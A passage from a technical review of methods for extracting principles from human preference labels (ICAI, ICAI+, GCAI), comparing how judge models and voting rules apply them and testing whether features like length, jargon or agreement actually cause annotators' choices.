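Suppose a constitution has three principles. "Select the more accurate response" was right on 70% of the training pairs, "select the more concise response" on 62%, and "select the friendlier response" on 60%. One response is correct but long and dry, while the other is short and friendly but contains a mistake. Majority vote picks the response with the mistake, by two votes to one, while priority vote picks the correct one. A tree could pick either, depending on what it learned from the training pairs. A judge model would probably pick the correct response, but perhaps only because its developers had trained it to treat mistakes as serious.

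Majority vote also makes the decision depend on how the list is worded. Adding the principle "select the response without factual errors" would tie the vote at two each, even though it would only repeat a consideration already on the list and nothing about the annotators would have changed.

### How much the executor matters

The experiments used three datasets (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena) and six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat). The test sets had 128 pairs for AlpacaEval and 400 for each of the other two datasets, and each constitution had 30 principles. The table gives averages over the 18 combinations of dataset and model for ordinary ICAI and for ICAI+, the variant that discards weak principles early and rewrites doubtful ones.

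| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with judge model, ICAI | Agreement with judge model, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With ICAI's principles, the judge model and majority vote disagree on 26.6% of pairs. Each pair has only two possible labels, so when the two executors disagree, exactly one of them matches the annotator. The judge model's accuracy is 3.8 points higher, so it alone is right on 15.2% of all pairs, and majority vote alone is right on 11.4%. Majority vote is therefore right in about 43% of their disagreements. The accuracy gap greatly understates how differently the two executors behave.

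Clifford and colleagues think the judge model does better because it can fill gaps in the constitution. It can give more weight to one principle, infer what a vague phrase means, or use criteria that aren't on the list. If so, some of its accuracy comes from its own preferences, but the researchers can't show how much because they report no score for the judge without principles. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o scored 64.1% with ICAI's principles and 68.0% with ICAI+'s. Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 73% without any principles on other test pairs from the same dataset.

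The judge model may also have had more information than the voting model. The published prompt for judging with the whole constitution includes the user's request, but the prompt for principle votes has space only for the two responses and the principles. Unless the researchers included the request in the text of each response, the voting model couldn't tell whether the user had asked for a short answer. This would make any principle that depends on what the user wanted much harder to apply.

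Performance on new pairs also suggests that the judge model relies less on the exact principles. Its accuracy with ICAI's principles fell only 1.9 points between the training and test pairs (from 66.4% to 64.5%), while majority vote's fell 8.8 points (from 69.5% to 60.7%). The comparison isn't quite fair to majority vote, because the researchers chose the principles to maximise its accuracy on the training pairs. Still, a judge that mostly followed its own preferences would show the same small drop.

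A decision tree can represent any way of combining the votes, but it needs too many branches to be practical for imitating a simple count. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree reproducing majority vote exactly for an odd number $d$ of principles needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints. For 29 principles, that minimum is 16,384, whereas a tree reproducing priority vote needs only 59. A tree small enough for a person to read will therefore tend to follow a few principles in order of priority, even if the annotators were adding up many small considerations.

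### Filtering and rewriting principles

Some disagreement between executors comes from poor principles, and ICAI can produce very poor ones. On AlpacaEval with DeepSeek, half of the 30 selected principles applied to no more than about two of the 520 training pairs, and at least half applied to no test pairs. The principles' accuracy averaged 88.0% on the training pairs, with a median of 100%, but averaged 59.4% on the test pairs.

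Such principles look excellent because they are tested on so few pairs. A principle unrelated to the annotators' choices would still match both labels on two pairs a quarter of the time. Clifford and colleagues' selection method then rewards it for correcting a couple of training labels. ICAI's default cut-off at 10% coverage would have removed most of these principles, so the problem is partly due to the selection method. But training accuracy on two pairs can't show whether a principle matched the labels by chance or was one that annotators followed but that rarely applies.

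ICAI+ tests each candidate on up to 100 labelled pairs before accepting it. The exact settings vary by model and dataset, but a typical run works like this:

1. The discoverer model proposes principles to explain individual choices, as in ICAI.
2. The judge model applies each principle to one pair after another.
3. The algorithm drops a principle if it has applied to fewer than 2% of the pairs after about 50 of them, or if fewer than 55% of its votes are correct once it has cast at least five.
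4. If its accuracy is between 55% and 65%, the discoverer model sees examples where the principle succeeded and failed, and rewrites it to correct the failures without losing the successes.
5. The rewritten principle goes through the same tests, and the process continues until 50 principles have passed.

ICAI's lists include principles such as "select the response that provides a conclusive and meaningful resolution". Two readers could easily disagree about what makes a resolution meaningful, especially if the response is a recipe. The ICAI+ lists have more principles with conditions. One favours the response that keeps exactly to any numerical limits in the request, unless it gets facts wrong or "omits key elements". A reader can check a 100-word limit by counting. The exception also settles what to do when a response of the right length gets facts wrong, although readers must still judge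 what the "key elements" are.

The early filter is harsh because it discards any principle that gets at least three of its first five votes wrong. A principle that is right 65% of the time has about a 24% chance of failing this way, and it faces the same test after every later vote. This saves money on weak candidates, but chance partly determines which good principles survive.

Majority vote was nevertheless more accurate with ICAI+ than with ICAI in 16 of the 18 combinations, and both exceptions involved GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model. The judge model was more accurate with ICAI+ in only 12. One would expect this difference if the rewritten principles stated some of what the judge model had been adding on its own, since majority vote has no other source for it.

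But better individual principles don't necessarily make a much better constitution. On Chatbot Arena with DeepSeek, ICAI+ raised the principles' average accuracy on test pairs from 58.5% to 67.9% and their coverage from 24.9% to 55.1%. Majority-vote accuracy rose by only two points, and the judge model's accuracy barely changed, slipping from 63.0% to 62.7%. If most of the principles are right on the same easy pairs and wrong on the same hard ones, making each more accurate does little for the combined result.

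### Different models, same principle

A judge model casts the votes that an executor then combines. To test whether these votes depend on the model, Clifford and colleagues took ten ICAI principles and ten ICAI+ principles from each discoverer model and had all six models apply them. They measured how often two models agreed that a principle applied and, when both marked it as applicable, how often they agreed on which response it favoured.

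| Comparison | Agree on whether the principle applies | Agree on which response it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, ICAI principles | 82.8% | 72.2% |
| Different models, ICAI+ principles | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| One model repeated | 87.0% | 80.5% |

(The paper's summary gives 73.0% as the figure for ICAI, but its tables show that this is the result for ICAI+.)

Two models guessing at random would agree on the favoured response half the time, so 72.2% agreement is only 22.2 percentage points above chance. The rewriting that made majority vote more accurate hardly changed the agreement rate.

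Much of the disagreement isn't about the meaning of the principles, though. A single model that repeats the task contradicts itself on 19.5% of votes, even though the researchers had set its temperature, which controls randomness in its output, to zero. A rough calculation separates this instability from lasting differences between models. Let $m$ be the share of votes on which two models' usual verdicts match. If those verdicts match, the models should agree as often as one model agrees with itself. If they are opposite, the models should agree only as often as one model contradicts itself:

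$$0.805\,m+0.195\,(1-m)=0.722.$$

This gives $m\approx 0.86$. So if all the models are equally unstable, two of them really interpret a principle differently on about 14% of the pairs where both apply it.

The weaker models account for much of even that difference. GPT-5.4-nano agreed with the other five models only 66% of the time on average. GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek agreed with each other 78% to 80% of the time, about as often as one model agrees with itself. With only three datasets, the figures for individual pairs of models are imprecise, but they suggest that capable models understand most extracted principles in similar ways. Disagreement may shrink further as models improve, or shift to harder principles that today's constitutions don't contain.

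Capable models may also agree on a wrong interpretation because they learned from similar text and human feedback. If they all treat "professional" as a synonym for "formal" when the annotators meant "competent", comparing their interpretations won't reveal the mistake.

### Does a constitution transfer?

Findeis and colleagues had earlier been more optimistic about transfer between models. When they gave Claude models a constitution that GPT-4o had extracted from the reversed AlpacaEval labels, the models lost some accuracy but still used it well. The researchers take this as a sign that their constitutions are not overfitted to one model and may express more general concepts that people can also understand.

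The two results are compatible, because Findeis and colleagues measured overall accuracy, whereas Clifford and colleagues measured agreement on individual votes. Two judges that each match 66% of the labels could agree with each other on as few as 32% of the pairs. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 55%. A constitution can therefore keep its score when another model applies it, even if that model chooses differently on many pairs.

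The reversed labels also make transfer easier than in ordinary use, because a few principles that make a judge favour worse responses may be enough, however it interprets their exact wording. Small differences in interpretation matter more on ordinary labels, where accuracy may conflict with brevity or friendliness. Findeis and colleagues also tested only one constitution, which they had picked for its performance, so the result shows that transfer is possible but not how often it works.

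Changing the discoverer model can produce a constitution with quite different content. Clifford and colleagues give an example from PRISM. DeepSeek's constitution matched 65.7% of the test labels and GPT-4o-mini's matched 66.0%, a difference of about one pair in 400. The first ten principles on each list had little in common:

| DeepSeek's constitution | GPT-4o-mini's constitution |
|---|---|
| Expresses understanding of the user's concern | Invites the user to elaborate |
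| Focuses on relationships between people | Gives practical advice on managing cash flow |
| Fully portrays a character's traits | Gives more detailed cleaning steps |
| Includes personal fulfilment as a goal | Avoids mentioning earlier failures with a recipe |

Someone who read only DeepSeek's list might conclude that PRISM participants wanted empathy, while someone who read only GPT-4o-mini's might conclude that they wanted practical help. These two extracted constitutions are a real example of the Rashomon effect. The researchers chose this pair because the two scores were so close, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

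The scores may also be close because both models, each judging the pairs with its own constitution, relied largely on preferences they share rather than on the lists. When majority vote decided instead, DeepSeek's constitution scored 65.2% and GPT-4o-mini's scored 60.8%. Chance could account for some of that difference on 400 pairs, but the gap suggests that DeepSeek's list described the labels better and that GPT-4o-mini made up for its weaker list when it judged the responses itself. Several of GPT-4o-mini's principles concern a single topic, such as cleaning or recipes, and apply to little of the rest of the dataset.

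### Longer and better written rules

Extracted principles are short, so their ambiguity could come from poor drafting. Studies of rules that people wrote for AI models suggest that careful drafting reduces ambiguity but doesn't eliminate it.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full OpenAI Model Spec, a long public document on how OpenAI's models should behave. They had each model judge whether each of 5,000 responses complied with it. Claude flagged 48.1% as violations or unclear cases, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini. Pairs of models agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of responses. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.42.

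The same correction for chance turns the 72.2% agreement on ICAI principles into a kappa of about 0.44. A document many pages long, with definitions and examples, thus produced no more agreement than single-sentence principles. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, though, because Zhang and colleagues generated their requests to force a choice between two values, which makes disagreement more likely than on ordinary requests.

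Careful readers can disagree about what a familiar word such as "accurate" means. In one example, a parent asks for a home-school science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change, and the response provides it. o3 rated the response compliant because it contained no false statements, while Claude rated it non-compliant because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. An extracted principle such as "select the more accurate response" would raise the same question of whether omissions make a response less accurate. The annotators' labels might answer that question for their dataset, but the principle doesn't record the answer.

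In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and had five open models judge whether responses in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that the response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%.

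Unanimity among five judges is a demanding standard, since all five would agree in only about half of cases even if each model independently departed from the usual verdict just 13% of the time. The rules were also harder to apply than the originals, because the researchers had turned comparisons between two responses into requirements for one. For example, a judge can more easily decide which of two responses shows more concern for humanity than whether a single reply about a spreadsheet formula shows enough.

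He and colleagues then tried two ways to reduce the disagreement. First, they told the judges how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or broadly, using 12 strategies based on how courts interpret statutes. Judges without such an instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five rules tested. They also had a model reword rules until readings based on the different strategies led to the same verdict. For one rule about torture and cruelty, this reduced disagreement from 0.265 to 0.027 on a scale of 0 to 1.

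The original version of that rule requires a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version requires only that it not "promote or condone" them. A pasta recipe satisfies the new rule but not the original, because it does nothing to oppose torture. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, even though the new one requires less. As He and colleagues acknowledge, greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent. ICAI+ carries a similar risk when it rewrites principles to match more labels, because a principle can match more labels without getting any closer to the annotators' reasons.

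### Human readers interpret rules too

One could object that this asks too much of a constitution, since people also have to interpret rules before applying them, and laws still have meaning when judges disagree. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, to argue that no list of principles could remove the need for interpretation. Even a clear principle can leave open which facts matter in a case or how much weight it should have against another principle, so reasonable people can accept the same principle and reach different verdicts.

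It would be unfair to reject extracted constitutions because a judge model has to interpret them, and making the principles longer won't remove that need. But courts interpret statutes with help and oversight that these constitutions lack. He and colleagues point out that courts can consult records of why lawmakers passed a statute and follow earlier decisions, and that a higher court can review their reading. Judges usually also have to explain their decisions in writing. Razeghi similarly recommends recording why one principle overrode another, so that others can examine the decision. A judge model that applies an extracted constitution typically returns only the letter of the response it prefers, and the preference labels don't record the annotators' reasons, so they can't settle a dispute about what a principle means.

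Unlike a law, an extracted constitution is also supposed to describe decisions that people have already made. Lawmakers tell people what to do in future cases, and can deliberately leave some decisions to them. But if an extracted constitution leaves the trade-off between accuracy and brevity to the judge model, readers can't learn from it how the annotators made that trade-off.

Even a constitution that scores well may mislead human readers. Suppose a judge model treats "more professional language" as a preference for longer sentences and technical terms, and reproduces 66% of the labels that way. A manager may think the principle means politeness. The score supports only the judge model's interpretation. Hers might reproduce only half of the labels, but she can't tell this from the wording or the score.

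Clifford and colleagues tested only models, so their results don't show whether people would agree more often than 72% of the time on what an extracted principle favours. Researchers could find out by asking several people to apply each principle to the same pairs as the judge model. If people mostly agree with each other but not with the model, the principle is clear and the model is misapplying it. If people disagree among themselves, the principle needs clearer wording or a few example cases. Neither result would show that the annotators had followed the principle, but they are unlikely to have based their choices on one that people can't apply consistently.

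## Whether the feature a principle names caused the choice

Even if every reader applied a principle in the same way, it could still name a feature that merely accompanied what the annotators wanted. ICAI's prompts make this easy to miss because they require the discoverer model to begin every principle with "Select the response that...". The observation that longer responses tended to win then becomes an instruction to select the longer response, which reads as if the annotators wanted length. The later steps check only how often the instruction matches the labels.

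### ICAI's study of biases

Findeis and colleagues used ICAI to search for such regularities. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena, and hand-picked the ones that looked like biases. GPT-4o-mini then applied these to about 13,000 pairs. The table gives the accuracy of five of them, with coverage in brackets.

| Response the principle favours | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | AlpacaEval |
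|---|---|---|---|
| Overly lengthy | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) | 52.2% (80.4%) |
| More concise and structured | 42.9% (95.5%) | 42.7% (94.6%) | 47.4% (98.6%) |
| Redundant | 39.7% (12.8%) | 35.1% (3.0%) | 44.7% (7.3%) |
| Written as a numbered list | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) | 73.4% (12.2%) |
| Definitive, without nuance | 57.1% (11.4%) | 49.1% (31.2%) | 58.6% (10.8%) |

We can learn very little about the annotators from the word "overly" in the first principle. GPT-4o-mini found the principle relevant to 97% of Chatbot Arena pairs, but it's unlikely that nearly every pair contains an excessively long response. The model was probably just voting for the longer response. The principle in favour of concise responses is almost the exact opposite, since the two principles' figures, 57.1% and 42.9%, add up to 100%.

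Annotators chose the response that GPT-4o-mini labeled redundant 35.1% of the time, though this figure covers just 225 or so pairs in PRISM. So people tended to choose longer responses but not repetitive ones, which suggests that they cared about what the extra text contained. This is only weak evidence, because a repetitive response may have other faults too.

### Why a longer response might win

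As in the blue-sky example, longer responses can win for different reasons, and what to do with the principle depends on the reason:

- If annotators want length, the principle is right and should stay, without the word "overly".
- If they want completeness, a principle about completeness should replace it. Keeping the old one would reward padding, and deleting it without a replacement would remove the only trace of something they value.
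- If length sways them unawares, the principle correctly describes their behaviour, but they would probably reject it. It belongs in an account of how they choose and not in the instructions for a model that is meant to serve them.

An accuracy of 57% can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose annotators ignore length and pick the more complete response 65% of the time, and the longer response is the more complete one in 75% of pairs. The longer response then wins in

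$$0.75 \times 0.65 + 0.25 \times 0.35 = 57.5\%$$

of pairs, which is about what ICAI found on Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The numbers are invented, but they show that the result needs no preference for length at all.

A preference for numbered lists is ambiguous in the same way. Annotators may find lists easier to follow, the models that write lists may also give better answers, or lists may look thorough.

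### Holding other features constant

One way to separate such explanations is to measure many features of each response and estimate the effect of each while the others stay the same. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this for 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own beliefs. They then fitted

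$$P(R_A \text{ preferred to } R_B)=\sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\phi_i\right),$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if response $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if response $B$ has more, and 0 if they don't differ. Because all the features are in one equation, $\alpha_i$ estimates what feature $i$ contributes when the other 22 are equal.

The model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthful responses were also more likely to win. Movva and colleagues used a simpler version of the same control, holding only length constant.

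Neither team changed anything that annotators saw, so "all else equal" covers only the features the teams measured, and only as accurately as they measured them. Measurement errors can matter a lot. In the invented example, suppose a model labels which response is more complete and is wrong 20% of the time. The table shows how often the longer response would then win.

| | With perfect labels | With 20% of labels wrong |
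|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the longer response is labelled more complete | 65% | 63% |
| Pairs where the longer response is labelled less complete | 35% | 48% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 55% |

With perfect labels, the average is 50%, which correctly shows that length has no effect. With the faulty labels, length seems to add about five points, although the annotators ignored it. That is almost as large as the biggest effects Sharma and colleagues report. Imperfect labels could therefore produce effects of this size, though this doesn't show that the reported effects are artefacts.

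Asking people to rate the features introduces a different error. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, included some responses written for a different prompt as an attention check. Annotators rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, faults that don't depend on the prompt. The researchers suspect that annotators form an overall impression first and that it influences their specific ratings. If so, a regression on those ratings would attribute to accuracy choices that annotators had already made for other reasons.

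It also isn't always clear what to hold constant. Detail makes a response longer, so comparing responses of equal length removes part of the usual difference between a detailed response and a sketchy one.

### Pairs where the features conflict

Researchers can also look at pairs in which two features favour different responses. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), applies this idea to agreement with the user. An annotator who picks the response that agrees with the user may want agreement, or may want a correct answer in a case where the user is right. These motives lead to different choices only when the user is wrong.

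The team had a language model grade how valid each user's claim was and how far each response agreed with it, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The analysis covers 41,783 graded examples from three datasets. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
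|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

If annotators cared only about correctness, the last row should be clearly negative. On Chatbot Arena it is strongly positive, so the principle "select the response that agrees with the user" seems to capture more than a preference for correct answers. On the other two datasets, the preference for agreement largely disappears when the user is wrong. All three datasets could yield this same principle, but it would be much more misleading for Community Alignment than for Chatbot Arena.

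The results for particular kinds of claim are less certain than the totals. The paper reports any group with more than 100 comparisons, and a group that small has a margin of error of more than ten points, so +3.4 and −2.3 may not differ from zero. The rows also differ in subject, not only in validity. A response that tells someone they behaved badly towards a friend may lose because it disagrees or because it lectures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't alter any responses, so they can't rule out lecturing as the cause.

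### Changing one feature

The most direct test is to edit a response so that it differs in one feature and see whether the choice changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, state exactly what such a test should measure when a reward model does the judging:

$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\,[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))].$$

$X$ is a prompt, $Y(1)$ is a response with the feature, $Y(0)$ is the same response without it, and $R$ is the reward model's score. The average treatment effect (ATE) can hide a difference between adding the feature to responses that lack it and removing it from responses that have it. For instance, padding a short response and trimming a long one may not have equal and opposite effects on the score.

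For annotators, the score becomes a choice. If $Z$ is the other response in the original pair, the effect of the feature is

$$P(Y(1)\text{ preferred to }Z)-P(Y(0)\text{ preferred to }Z).$$

If length caused annotators to choose a response, shortening it without changing anything else should make it lose to the same rival more often.

Only one of the two versions exists, and whoever writes the other may change more than intended. To demonstrate this, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to make those reviews begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. In one example, the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if the initial consonant had raised it.

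Their solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turns the new version back into a review that begins with a vowel, and the researchers compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. For a response $y$ that has the feature, the estimate is

$$R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1))-R(\text{Re}(y,0)),$$

where $\text{Re}(y,0)$ means rewriting $y$ without the feature and $\text{Re}(\cdot,1)$ means putting it back. Neither rewrite has typos. Both score −5.6 in the example, so the first letter correctly appears to have no effect.

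Reber and colleagues prove that the method works, assuming that unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's effect. Correcting typos meets the first assumption, because GPT-4o does it whatever the task. Changes that accompany a change in length may not meet it, because a model might add examples and caveats when asked to lengthen a response and remove them when asked to shorten it. Those changes would depend on the direction, so they wouldn't cancel.

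An experimenter also cannot change a response's length alone, because the added words have content. They can repeat the response, qualify it or add new points, and annotators may react differently to each. The experimenter has to choose one, and the result may not hold for the others.

When Reber and colleagues applied their method to several leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short responses suggested. They conclude that the length bias may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. One model whose developers had tried to remove its length bias had improved less than it seemed, and may have started to penalise complexity instead. All these experiments tested reward models, so they don't show what causes people's choices.

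### Showing edited responses to people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the same double rewriting but also had people judge the results. They had GPT-4o write 100 pairs for each of five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For length, it was told to make the response longer and change nothing else. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions were technical.

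The table compares the judges' choices with those of four reward models. The first column shows how often the response with the feature won in unedited pairs. The length figure is ICAI's result on Chatbot Arena. The jargon and structure figures come from 2,500 pairs in the reward models' training data, counting only pairs in which one response had the feature and the other didn't.

| Feature | Ordinary pairs | Edited pairs, people | Edited pairs, reward models |
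|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 57.1% | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| More jargon | 54.4% | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| More structure | 65.5% | about 90% | about 90% |

The questions in the length test came from Chatbot Arena, where longer responses usually win. When the extra length added little or nothing, people chose the shorter response about two times out of three. This result is based on the 89 pairs left after excluding ties, so the margin of error is about ten points, and the longer response's win rate is clearly below half. This is evidence against a general preference for length and fits the idea that Chatbot Arena's voters wanted the content that longer responses usually contain.

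The comparison isn't perfect, because the voters and the crowdworkers were different people. The correlation between length and the labels was about the same in the reward models' training data as in the edited pairs, so the reversal appears only in the comparison with Chatbot Arena.

Jargon shows a similar reversal. In ordinary data, responses with jargon win slightly more often than they lose, possibly because technical terms often come with expert answers. But people disliked jargon when GPT-4o was instructed to add it. The instruction asked for "advanced jargon", which probably produced more of it than most responses contain. A principle such as "select the response that uses technical terminology" would fit the training labels but mislead anyone who used it to write responses.

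People chose the structured version in the great majority of edited pairs, so a principle favouring numbered lists probably names something that causes choices. The paper's appendix, though, repeats the instruction for removing agreeable language where it should give the one for removing structure. This may be just a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the two versions differed in ways the researchers hadn't intended.

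The test probably underestimates influences that people don't notice. The two versions say nearly the same thing, so padding stands out, and the crowdworkers had to justify every choice in writing. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that isolating a feature makes it more salient. Someone who rejects obvious padding here might still be impressed by a long response when the two responses differ in many other ways. A better test would pair each version with the response it was originally compared against and show the two pairs to different annotators, so that nobody could tell what had changed. This would measure the effect in the formula for annotators, but none of these studies did it.

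Even a perfect edit test couldn't show whether annotators find lists useful or are merely impressed by them, because the list caused the choice in both cases.

### When tone changes what seems true

Some features may influence annotators' choices by changing how they perceive the quality they are looking for. Hosking and colleagues tested this for assertiveness by producing 1,500 responses, some with hidden instructions to sound authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Other instructions varied the complexity of the language. One group of people rated the responses' quality, and another marked their errors. The instructions could have changed how many errors the responses actually contained, so the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

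The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Tone therefore seems to have changed how accurate a response appeared to the crowdworkers.

This experiment changed what people read, but less cleanly than an edit would have. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers excluded refusals from the main results, but the remaining cautious responses also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors. The main outcome was also the errors people marked, not which of two responses they preferred. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues point out that good responses may strike people as more assertive.

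Annotators might look for the more accurate response but judge accuracy partly by tone. "Select the more accurate response" would then describe their aim, and "select the response that presents a definitive stance" would describe part of what influenced their choice. A constitution with only the first principle would leave out the influence of tone, and one with only the second would make the annotators seem indifferent to accuracy.

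Findeis and colleagues suggest a more favourable explanation for ICAI's principle about definitive stances, which is that annotators may have been reacting against models that hedge too much. Researchers could test this by writing confident and cautious versions of the same claims, half of them true and half false. Annotators who only dislike hedging should still reject confident falsehoods when they can recognise them, while annotators misled by tone would accept more of those falsehoods.

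### Models can learn a feature that nobody wanted

The edited pairs support the argument that an unintended principle still matters because a reward model may learn it. On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models'. The models had apparently learned to score responses higher for features that people mildly disliked.

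Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe how this could happen even if the annotators make no mistakes. If users in a dataset are mostly right, annotators will often choose the response that agrees with the user because it is correct. A model trained on those choices may still learn to agree with users who are wrong.

It isn't certain that the reward models learned these preferences from the labels, because the models began as language models and may already have had some of them. Still, a developer who finds a principle favouring "overly lengthy" responses in a constitution has good reason to check whether the trained model pads its answers.

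The developer's next step should depend on why the principle fits. Findeis and colleagues suggest filtering or rebalancing the pairs that support an unwanted principle, or labelling new pairs with an edited constitution. In the invented example about completeness, the longer response is also more complete in 85% of the pairs it wins, so filtering out all the pairs it wins would mostly remove good evidence about what annotators want.

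Bharadwaj and colleagues instead trained the reward models further on new pairs. They made each one by taking a pair in which neither response had the unwanted feature and having GPT-4o add it to the losing response, leaving the winner unchanged. The models' preference for longer responses fell by about 15 percentage points, and their preference for jargon by about 26. The models' disagreement with people also fell clearly for jargon and vagueness.

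For structure, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. With about 100 test pairs, that increase could be chance, but the researchers attribute it to overcorrection, because they had trained the models to avoid structure when the models already favoured it about as often as people did.

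## Asking people for their reasons and for their view of the result

An edited pair can show that an annotator chose a response because of its numbered list, but not whether she found the list useful or only thought it looked thorough. To find out, researchers can ask for her reason when she makes the choice, which gives the extraction algorithm information that labels lack. They can also show her the finished constitution and ask whether she accepts it, which directly tests endorsed faithfulness. The largest project to try both asked one group for their reasons and a different group whether they accepted the constitution.

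### Two choices with their reasons attached

In the "flurk in my glooben" example from HelpSteer2, the label suggests that the longer reply won because it gave more detail, but the annotator's written reason, quoted by Bell and colleagues, was about tone. She liked that the longer reply asked its question considerately and left room for the playful exchange that the nonsense words seemed to invite. She also thought that both replies were polite and that the winner was only "slightly better", so a label that records only a win omits how close the two replies were.

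In another HelpSteer2 pair, a user asks the model to explain a topic in depth without naming one. One reply asks which topic, and the other asks the same question but adds a plan for the explanation, with simple language, examples and a summary. The longer reply won again, and this time the annotator wrote that its structured and detailed plan made it slightly more helpful. Here the guess about detail would have been right. The longer reply won for different reasons in the two pairs, but the labels alone don't show this.

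### How GCAI turns reasons into principles

Bell and colleagues built a version of ICAI, called Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), that starts from such reasons. It draws contextual principles from the reasons people gave for particular choices in a subset of HelpSteer2. It draws general principles from survey statements in which PRISM participants described what they want from AI whatever the task.

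For each HelpSteer2 choice, GPT-4.1-mini reads the prompt, the two responses and the written reason, and rewrites the reason as a principle. It is instructed to leave out specifics and to write only one principle unless the reason clearly contains several. It might well turn the flurk reason into a principle about a considerate tone and drop the remark about playfulness. The written reason replaces the model's guess about why the annotator chose as she did, but the model still selects which part of her reason to treat as general.

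GPT-4.1 splits the PRISM statements into separate principles. One participant wanted an AI that was friendly and uplifting, showed her nothing vile or unethical, remembered past conversations, and was always respectful. The published result has three principles and leaves out respect, though the paper may have shortened the example. The split also turns her request, "Do not show me any vile or unethical responses", into a principle that forbids the AI to provide such responses to anyone.

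GCAI then groups similar principles, using a different method for each kind. For the general ones it uses proportionally fair clustering, which aims to give every sufficiently large group of like-minded statements a cluster of its own. About three statements are enough. Bell and colleagues don't recommend this for the contextual principles, because annotators don't choose their prompts. If few prompts raise privacy, few reasons will mention it, however much the annotators care. The contextual principles go through the similarity threshold instead. GPT-4.1 then condenses the central principles of a cluster into one, again with instructions to leave out contextual details. (When it summarised whole clusters, some of the results were long lists of everything in them.)

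The last step chooses which principles enter the constitution. For each contextual principle, a language model says which response in a pair fits it better, or that it isn't relevant, and the score is

$$\frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{relevant pairs}+9}.$$

The 9 in the formula penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right on 70 of 100 relevant pairs scores 64%, and one that is never wrong needs 17 relevant pairs to score higher. This penalty is less strict than ICAI's 10% cut-off, but only the top five contextual principles are kept, so a rare commitment is still unlikely to be included.

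The written reasons therefore determine which contextual principles become candidates, while the labels and a judge model determine which candidates are kept, much as in ICAI. A principle about format that is easier for the judge model to apply can still be chosen over one about accuracy, even if many more annotators gave accuracy as their reason.

General principles have no labels to predict, so GCAI ranks them by how close together the statements in a cluster lie in the embedding space. Bell and colleagues treat this closeness as a rough sign of consensus, but it at least partly measures similar wording. A principle drawn from three people who write almost the same sentence about politeness could outrank one drawn from thirty people who each describe their worries about privacy differently.

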